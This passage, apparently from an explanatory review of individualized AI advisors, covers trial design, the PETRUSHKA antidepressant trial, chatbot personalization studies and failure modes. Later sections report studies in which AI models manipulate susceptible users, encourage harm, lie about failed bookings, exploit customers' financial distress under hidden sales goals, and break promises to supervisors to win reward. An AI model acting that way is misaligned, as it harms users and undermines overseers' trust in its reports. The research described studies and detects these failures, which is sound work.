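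The correct rule appears to be 1.6 points worse than giving everyone the same schedule, but it is actually 8 points better. An evaluation meant to catch this mistake would confirm it, even if it used the doubly robust estimator or held-out records.

A sensitivity analysis would at least show how uncertain the rule's advantage is. If hidden traits could change the odds of choosing the schedule by a factor of 2, the advantage could be anything from −11 to +9 points. Kapelner and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting only data from randomized trials. Three of the four datasets in Li and Brunskill also came from trials, and the fourth, the joke data, imitated one.

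### How many people a trial needs

To settle the matter, the designers could randomly assign users to the individualized rule or to the schedule. The usual approximation for the number of people in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares expected to sleep well. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive if there is no difference, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 56% against 48%, n = 7.84 × 0.496 / 0.0064, or about 610 people per arm.

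| Comparison | Difference | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 56% against 41% (usual practice) | 15 points | 170 |
| 56% against 48% (the schedule for everyone) | 8 points | 610 |
| 52% against 48% | 4 points | 2,450 |
| 50% against 48% | 2 points | 9,800 |

When traits predict effects weakly, an individualized rule may improve on common advice by only 2 points, and detecting that improvement takes a trial of nearly 20,000 people. Comparing the rule with usual practice instead is tempting because the trial is much smaller.

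The designers could avoid most of this recruitment by randomizing only shift workers. Day workers get the schedule in both arms, so they add noise to the comparison but no information. Detecting a difference between 50% and 30% among shift workers takes about 90 people per arm. To find those 180 shift workers, the designers would need to recruit about 450 users instead of 1,220.

The smaller trial tests the choice of advice but not the experience of getting it. If users try harder because they believe the advisor chose something specially for them, day workers would benefit too, and only the larger trial would include that benefit. But the larger trial could mix the effect of feeling understood with the effect of better choices. To separate the two effects, the designers would have to ask everyone the same questions, write every reply in an equally personal style, and vary only what the advisor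 recommends.

### Matching antidepressants to patients

PETRUSHKA, the antidepressant tool mentioned earlier, has been tested in a large trial. According to *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility*, its developers used data from 130 trials with over 40,000 participants and the health records of more than 25 million English patients. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* describes how the tool combines predictions for each patient with preferences about side effects to produce a ranked list for the patient and doctor to discuss.

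Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues randomly assigned 540 patients in Brazil, Canada and the UK to a decision-support tool or to usual care (*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, *JAMA*, 2026). Doctors providing usual care relied solely on their own judgement, according to the trial's public registration (*Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression*, ISRCTN, 2022).

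| | PETRUSHKA | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the prescribed drug within 8 weeks | 17% | 27% |
| Stopped it because of side effects | 9% | 16% |
| Self-rated depression at 24 weeks (0 to 27, lower is better) | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Self-rated anxiety at 24 weeks (0 to 21, lower is better) | 4.6 | 5.8 |

The first result is the main one and the most reliable. Among 493 patients, the risk of stopping was 38% lower with the tool after adjustment (95% confidence interval 12% to 56%). The evidence on symptoms is weaker. Self-rated symptoms didn't differ significantly at eight weeks, and depression scores at 24 weeks are available for only 129 patients in each group, so about half are missing. Patients also knew which group they were in. Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports that assessors who did not know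 patients' groups found no significant difference in symptoms at either 8 or 24 weeks.

The trial gives good evidence that the whole package helps people stay on their first drug, but it doesn't show whether individualizing the advice made the difference, partly because the two groups took different drugs. According to Psychiatric News Alert, 81% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group got mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine, while 52% of those in usual care got sertraline. Doctors might have done equally well by prescribing escitalopram to everyone who could safely take it.

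The other reason is that using the tool involved asking patients what they wanted, and people may persist with a drug because they helped to choose it. In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani acknowledges that the trial can't separate this effect from that of better matching, and says the team is designing a double-blind trial to do so.

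The researchers rejected a placebo version of the tool because they feared that its random recommendations could harm patients, according to a passage quoted in Gratzer (2026). A comparison tool could instead ask the same questions and then recommend the best common drug, which would both answer the ethical objection and test individualization.

The tool's apparent failure with psychiatrists is also hard to interpret. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that 16% of primary care patients stopped with the tool and 28% without it, but that psychiatrists' patients showed no significant difference. The researchers and Gregory Simon, who wrote an accompanying editorial, suggest that psychiatrists already choose well, but subtracting the primary care patients from the totals leaves only 33 people: 5 of 15 stopped with the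 tool and 3 of 18 without it. That is too few to show whether the tool helps psychiatrists, hinders them or makes no difference.

### Personal information in a chatbot's instructions

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested individualization in the experiment with 20-minute conversations mentioned earlier. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o. About a ninth talked about a hobby. The others discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, using one of eight versions of the chatbot. The versions covered every combination of including or omitting three features: instructions that emphasized safety, instructions to give concrete advice, and personal information about the user (demographics, questionnaire scores and answers to questions about the problem). About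 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

The researchers randomized personal information separately from the other two features, so its effect is the difference between the four versions that had it and the four that didn't. Including personal information raised the share of people who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and well-being at follow-up by 0.05 on a score that combined many questionnaires (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08).

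People who got personalized advice about a problem were no better off at follow-up than people who had chatted about hobbies. The estimated difference was almost zero (−0.06 to 0.06). Right after the conversation, the advice group felt slightly worse. Luettgau and colleagues think personal information probably offset some of the discomfort of discussing a problem but added no real benefit.

People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. But the same was true in the hobby group, so the difference may reflect the kind of people who follow advice. Participants also self-reported whether they had followed the advice.

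Of the trials described here, this one comes closest to isolating individualization, but it isolates only the effect of information supplied in advance. Users of the "non-personalised" versions still spent 20 minutes describing their own situation, and the chatbot could adapt to whatever they wrote. The trial therefore compared more individualized advice with less individualized advice. A test against common advice would need a version that gave the same advice to everyone with the same kind of problem.

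### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, analysed 992 participants who had talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version of the chatbot had no information about them, one received summaries of their earlier conversations, and one received a summary of a survey they had filled in beforehand. Participants clearly noticed the personalization, but it made no significant difference to how close they felt to the chatbot, how useful they found it, or how much they regretted what they had shared.

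Most of the changes happened in all three groups. Over the five days, participants came to feel closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. The researchers attribute these changes to repeated exposure, which is plausible. Without the non-personalized group, they could easily have credited personalization instead. But everyone talked to a chatbot every day, and each day had its own topic, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of exposure from the effects of the topics or the passing of time.

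After the first session, participants in both personalized groups were less ready to take the advice than those in the non-personalized group. The version with memory had no earlier conversations to remember at that point, but it already had the same instructions on how to personalize as the survey version. The researchers suggest that these instructions may explain the difference. If so, later comparisons also mix the effect of knowing the user with the effect of a different prompt. The study measured attitudes and behaviour towards the chatbot and towards advice, and did not check whether anyone's relationships improved.

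### Why harm to small groups is hard to rule out

A rule can beat common advice on average and still be worse for some people. Suppose night-shift nurses make up 5% of the sleep advisor's users, and the rule lowers their chance of sleeping well by 20 points. This lowers the overall average by 1 point. A trial with 610 people per arm would include about 30 nurses in each, and would detect the harm only about a third of the time. The designers would need 610 nurses per arm to detect a harm of 8 points as reliably as the trial detects the average gain. If they recruit from all users, they would need 12,200 people per arm.

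*When Personalization Harms* (Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to this kind of harm. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) describes one of that paper's examples, a model that classifies sleep apnea (repeated stops in breathing during sleep). Adding age and sex made the model more accurate overall but increased its errors for older women and younger men.

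Monteiro Paes and colleagues proposed in 2022 to judge a personalized model by the group that gains least:

γ = the smallest value, over all groups s, of C(generic, s) − C(personalized, s),

where C is a model's average error in a group. If γ is negative, at least one group would be better off with the generic model. They also showed that data often can't establish whether γ is positive, but their theory covered only yes-or-no measures, such as whether a prediction is right, and assumed groups of equal size.

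Cornelis and colleagues extended the theory to unequal groups and to outcomes on a scale. For right-or-wrong predictions with k yes-or-no traits, which define 2ᵏ groups of equal size, each group must contain at least

m = ln(1 + 4 · 2ᵏ · (1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

people. Here ε is the gain that every group should get, and v is the highest acceptable error rate of the test. That rate is the average of two risks: wrongly concluding that every group benefits, and failing to notice when every group does. Guessing has an error rate of 50%. The table applies the formula to a gain of 5 percentage points and a lenient error rate of 25%.

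| Yes-or-no traits | Groups | Minimum per group | Minimum in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 440 | 880 |
| 2 | 4 | 645 | 2,580 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,400 | 45,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,776 | 2.8 million |

No test can reach that error rate in the worst case with fewer people, and a good test may not exist even with more. Predictions are also easier to test, because an analyst can run both models on the same patient and see which was right, but can't do the same with two kinds of advice.

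Cornelis and colleagues used hospital records to train two models to predict whether patients in critical care would stay more than three days. Only the second model used age and race. Among 13,337 test patients, it was right 0.26 percentage points more often than the first, but among the 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45, it was right 2.16 points less often. Any test for a gain of at least 0.2 points in every group would have an error rate above 40%, so the data are insufficient to determine whether personalization helps everyone or harms some.

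Measuring outcomes more finely can help. When the models predicted the length of stay itself, predictions improved in all four groups, and the theoretical minimum error rate was below 5%. Similarly, designers of a sleep advisor may learn more from hours of sleep than from a yes-or-no answer about sleeping well. A model's explanations still need separate checks. Cornelis and colleagues prove that personalization can improve explanations for some groups and worsen them for others, even when the model's predictions are equally accurate for everyone.

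Cornelis and colleagues expect a cautious hospital to keep the generic model if it is impossible to verify that every group would benefit from a personalized one. That is reasonable when personal data are sensitive or costly to collect, but common advice can also harm small groups. In the sleep example, if the designers required proof that every group gains from individual advice, the advisor would keep recommending the schedule to shift workers. The designers would do better to choose in advance a few groups they have reason to worry about, recruit extra members of each, and compare both kinds of advice within each group.

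## How individualized advisors go wrong and how to notice it

An advisor that beat common advice in a trial can get worse after launch, even if nobody changes its design. Developers often keep training it on users' reactions, and its advice changes what users want, how they react and what the records contain.

### Changing the person to fit the objective

Suppose the choir singer would now give a month of singing 2 points and a month of early nights −1. A month of early nights would change her tastes, and from then on she would give early nights 3 points a month and singing 0. Whether early nights are good advice depends on whether we use her current scores or her later ones.

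| Who scores | Singing, 3 months | Early nights, 3 months | Singing, 12 months | Early nights, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The singer as she is now | 6 | −3 | 24 | −12 |
| The singer as she is each month | 6 | 5 | 24 | 32 |
| The singer as she is at the end | 6 | 9 | 24 | 36 |

She prefers singing now, but she would come to prefer early nights if she kept them. Her monthly scores add up to more for singing over three months but more for early nights over a year, because by then the good months of early nights outweigh the bad first one.

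Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem formally. They write a person's score as R(sₜ, aₜ; θ), where sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ is the system's action, and θ is everything about the person that affects their judgement, including beliefs and emotions. The three rows of the table correspond to

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀), Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ) and Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ_H),

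where θ₀ is the person at the start, θₜ the person at time t and θ_H the person at the end.

In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He scores the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. A system that adds up his scores as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that uses his final scores will convert him even if it plans only one step ahead. Using his initial scores protects him, unless he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences. In that case, the system will keep him a conspiracy theorist and convert him back if he changes his mind.

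Relying on initial scores can also lead people into lives they will dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man dreams of being a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An advisor that optimized for his original dream would make him a poet and keep him one.

Carroll and colleagues compare existing recommender systems trained on clicks to the version that adds up scores moment by moment, and chatbots trained on ratings of finished replies to the version that uses final scores. Making a system plan less far ahead rules out slow persuasion, but it can encourage clickbait, which attracts attention but loses trust over time.

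Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious one lets a system act only if every self the person could become would prefer the result to having no system. Under that objective, the sleep advisor could never recommend early nights to the singer, because her present self objects. But the table would look the same if she were learning to enjoy exercise, a change most people would welcome, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which kinds of influence are acceptable.

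The sign of this failure is that users' aims drift towards whatever the advisor can easily satisfy, faster than those of similar people without it. Detecting this requires a comparison group, because people's aims change anyway. Some preferences are fairly stable. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. But they saw their earlier statements before answering, and those statements were about chatbots rather than how to live.

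As a safeguard, designers can record what a user wants and why before the advisor gives advice, and later ask whether the user welcomes any change in those wants. This gives weight to the user's earlier wants, which may not deserve it. The user's later answer is also weak evidence, for the same reasons that later endorsement is.

### Singling out susceptible users

An advisor trained on approval can also learn which users approve of bad advice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, it talked to the simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. Training then made its replies more like those in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations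 and less like those in the worst-rated.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or drinking. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage the harmful behaviour. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, wanted to take medicines from work and sell them. The trained chatbot praised the plan and explained how to do it unnoticed.

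Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest. Its notes described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent, but such descriptions weren't necessary. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the chatbot learned to encourage people who liked red and not those who liked blue.

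In another version, half the users were susceptible, but both types started with identical messages, so the chatbot had to infer a user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. Targeting can therefore also hurt users the system misclassifies.

Averages across all users hide this failure. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from the 2% of users who get harmful replies. A better check is to send the same question with different user descriptions and compare the answers.

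The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful therapy replies, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in a booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking instead. Asking the chatbot for its reasons didn't help, because it nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being.

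These experiments show that ordinary training can produce targeting, but they don't show how often it does, because Williams and colleagues designed the users to reward bad replies. Later work suggests that when personal information makes chatbots more agreeable, it usually does so across many user profiles rather than just a few. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined questions where a user profile led to sycophantic answers. For 57.8% of these questions, at least three-quarters of the profiles had this effect, and for only 5.5%, a quarter or fewer did. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), stored user profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout.

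*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of someone as different from the user as possible. If both profiles make the model more agreeable, the problem is general, but if only the user's own profile does, the model is adapting its agreement to the person.

Companies can also cause targeting through instructions, without training on feedback. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to promote an option they would not normally recommend. In one example, an airline customer with very little money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal, but when given one, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take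 the voucher.

Fourteen of the models pushed the company's option, and the exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve of the fourteen used customers' distress or money troubles to push it. Among the nine open models, the hidden goal increased such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more when customers said money was tight than when they said it was no issue. Customers may not notice the pressure. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisors with a hidden goal raised participants' odds of choosing the worse option at least fivefold, but participants still rated them as helpful.

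Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors that identified exploitative replies with 79% accuracy, compared with an average of at most 62% for language models without special training. That is too low to rely on alone. If 2% of replies were exploitative and a detector correctly classified 79% of both exploitative and non-exploitative replies, only about 7% of the replies it flagged would be exploitative. Someone would have to read many private conversations to rule out the rest. The detectors also did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

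Exploitative replies don't always succeed, so it's also useful to measure how they affect people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both how often models use manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and behaviour change. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India.

### Learning to please the scorer

A system trained to get high scores may learn to do whatever it predicts the scorer will reward, even if its users or developers want something else. This is called *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically as long as the scorer rewards what people want.

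Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them:

1. Generate thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and memos, which state that the scorer rewards one thing and the developer's leadership wants the opposite.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents. They describe what each party wants but never how an AI system behaves, so the model can't simply imitate them.
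3. Train a second copy on documents in which the two parties' wishes are swapped.
4. Give both copies the same task. The more their behaviour follows the scorer's supposed wishes, the more reward-seeking the original model is.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents stated that the scorer rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% if they stated that it rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model became much more sensitive during training to what the scorer rewarded.

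In a separate comparison, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests was more reward-seeking than the original model. Its preference for a coding style shifted towards the scorer's by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model might show no effect just because the artificial documents didn't work well. They suggest a sudden rise in the measure could one day serve as an early warning during training, but this needs more testing.

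The experiments didn't involve advice, but a reward model built for one person creates the same opportunity. It approximates the user's judgment from a small number of choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general problem as optimizing an estimate r̂ in place of the true utility u. Training moves the replies away from those that people judged and towards ones where r̂ may be much higher than u.

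Like the pick of many pieces of advice, the highest-scoring of many replies tends to look better than it is, and more so when the scorer's errors are larger. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that limited and narrow feedback makes this worse for personal reward models. For example, if a personal model has learned that the singer likes replies that mention music, the advisor could get high scores by mentioning music in every reply, whatever bedtime it recommends.

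The simplest sign is a score that keeps rising while an outcome not used in training, such as sleep recorded in a diary, stays the same or gets worse. Developers could also adapt the test with artificial documents, but each copy in the main experiments needed about 9,000 of them. That is feasible for an occasional check of a shared model, but not for every user.

Two safeguards are penalizing replies with uncertain scores and combining the personal reward with a shared safety model. Both pull replies towards common advice. The penalty does this most for users with unusual tastes, whose scores are more uncertain because the training data contain few people like them.

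### Erasing the evidence

An individualized rule can also eliminate the overlap needed to correct it. Suppose that most shift workers in the records followed the schedule, and 30% of them slept well. The few who tried relaxation had the worst insomnia, and only 25% of them slept well, although 50% would if all shift workers tried it. The advisor learns to recommend the schedule to every shift worker. Each month 30% of them sleep well, as predicted, so nothing looks wrong. Since no new shift workers try relaxation, there is no new data to correct the 25% estimate.

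The opposite mistake is easier to find. If the advisor had overrated the schedule, fewer people than predicted would sleep well, and the designers could investigate. When an advisor gives all similar people the same advice, its designers can learn that this advice is worse than expected, but not that the alternative is better. Retraining the advisor on its own logs doesn't help, because they contain more and more shift workers on the schedule and none on relaxation.

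Designers can spot the problem by counting how many recent users of each kind got each kind of advice. They can fix it by giving a small random share of people the other advice and logging the probability used, so that analysts can weight the results correctly. Suppose 400 new shift workers arrive each month and a random 5% (20 people) get relaxation advice. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 30%, the designers need about 50 people on relaxation, which takes two and a half months. If the true figure for relaxation were 35% instead of 50%, they would need about 750 people, which would take over three years.

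If the advisor was right, random advice gives some people the worse option. If relaxation were 20 points worse than the schedule, four fewer people a month would sleep well. The designers can limit this by randomizing only when both options are reasonable and stopping once it is clear which works better.

It also raises the question of consent, since people who ask for advice usually expect the advisor's best guess. *Tailored to you*, the Google DeepMind study of relationship advice, is one example of how researchers treat participants. An ethics board approved the study, and the researchers paid participants, told them afterwards which version of the chatbot they had used, and then let them have their data deleted. But the researchers had presented the initial survey as an eligibility check, and the chatbot used some participants' answers to personalize its advice.

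A sleep app's developers could instead tell users in advance that the app sometimes chooses at random between two reasonable options, and let them opt out. Those who stay in may differ from those who leave, so the results may not apply to everyone. Letting people delete their data also removes some of the evidence. These drawbacks are worth accepting, because otherwise the developers would have to experiment on people without their knowledge or stop learning whether the advice is right.

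### Old records and private traits

An advisor that relies on what it has learned about a person can keep them from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. It then encourages those thoughts, though he might otherwise have questioned them. Retraining the chatbot may not help, since by then he may ask for more of that encouragement.

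The problem can also be as ordinary as outdated information. If the singer leaves the choir for other reasons, an advisor that remembers it may keep her Thursday evenings free for years. The sign is advice that stays the same after the person's circumstances or aims have changed. Designers can test for this by changing one fact in a conversation and checking whether the advice changes when it should. They can also let stored information expire and have the advisor ask again, though it will then ask more questions and forget some things that are still true.

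Learning more about people makes advice more precise but also makes them easier to identify. For example, knowing why day workers slept poorly narrowed the possible range of harm. But just twenty yes-or-no traits have about a million possible combinations. If people were spread evenly among these, about 99% of those in a database of 10,000 would have a unique combination. Real traits are less evenly spread, but many people can still be identifiable after their names are removed.

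Personal information can also help someone other than the user. Jiang and colleagues' models exploited the kind of detail that a good advisor needs, such as how much money a customer has. Findings differ on how much such information adds to persuasion. *Tailored to you* cites one study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones, and another on political issues in which personalization mattered less than the model's size or how developers had trained it.

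Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a 100-point scale, how acceptable they found six ways of personalizing a chatbot. Methods based on what people deliberately tell the system, such as stated preferences or ratings, averaged 74.2. Methods that infer things about them, for example from their chat history or psychological characteristics, averaged 52.5. People are therefore likely to prefer an advisor that asks about the choir to one that infers it from old messages.

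*One Adapts to Any* recommends clear consent, storing as little data as possible, and keeping it for a limited time. These limits on data conflict with some of the other safeguards. Designers can't check whether a user's aims have drifted over two years if they delete everything after three months, and they can't look for harm to a small group if they never record who belongs to it. One compromise is to keep detailed records only for volunteers, but they may differ from other users.

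### How far to individualize

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) argues for a policy framework that sets common limits and lets systems adapt to each person within them. It warns that personalized models could reinforce people's biases, reduce them to fixed identities and narrow the information they see. Public chatbots such as ChatGPT did not offer this kind of personalization then, but it is now standard. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) emphasizes the individual.

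Limits that apply to every advisor are most useful against harm that users can't see, such as manipulation by an advisor they rate as helpful. A rule against using someone's distress to push them into a quick decision would hardly restrict honest advisors. Limits on the content of advice are harder to justify, because advice that is dangerous for most people may be right for a few. Someone also has to set the limits, and companies have an interest in keeping them loose.

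Another approach is to let users set the goals and overrule the system, as Anderson and colleagues propose. This suits trade-offs that can't be resolved from records, such as sleep against singing. But it doesn't determine which of a user's wishes should count. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Her original request was pointless if she can always overrule the assistant, but if she can't, the assistant is enforcing a request she no longer agrees with. Letting users overrule the advisor also does little to protect those whose wishes it has already changed.

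An advisor could instead describe the likely results of each option and let the person weigh them. The singer would learn that 60% of people like her sleep well on the schedule and 40% with relaxation, and that the schedule would probably mean leaving the choir. This avoids guessing her utility weights. But the advisor still influences her by choosing which results to mention and in what order, and it leaves the decision to people who may have come because they felt unable to make it. Many people also want more than information. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the share who asked for personalized guidance when describing their ideal AI rose from 42.2% to 49.8% in two years.

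A designer can combine these approaches. Limits that apply to every user can rule out manipulation, and users can set the goals for ordinary decisions. When a choice is likely to change what the person values, the case for giving information without a recommendation is stronger, because no version of the person can judge the choice neutrally. Such choices are hard to recognize in time. For example, a new bedtime for the singer looks like an ordinary decision if the advisor doesn't yet know about the choir.

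| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the person to fit the objective | Aims drift faster than among similar people without the advisor | Record aims before giving advice, and ask later whether the change is welcome |
| Singling out susceptible users | The same question gets worse advice when the user description changes | Test with varied descriptions, and don't train on approval alone |
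| Pleasing the scorer | Scores rise but outcomes not used in training don't | Penalize uncertain scores, and add a shared safety model |
| Erasing the evidence | Everyone of one kind gets the same advice | Randomize a small share, with consent |
| Confining people to their past | Advice stays the same when circumstances change | Let stored information expire, and ask again |
| Exposing private traits | Stored details identify people or help a company put pressure on them | Ask openly, store little and delete early |
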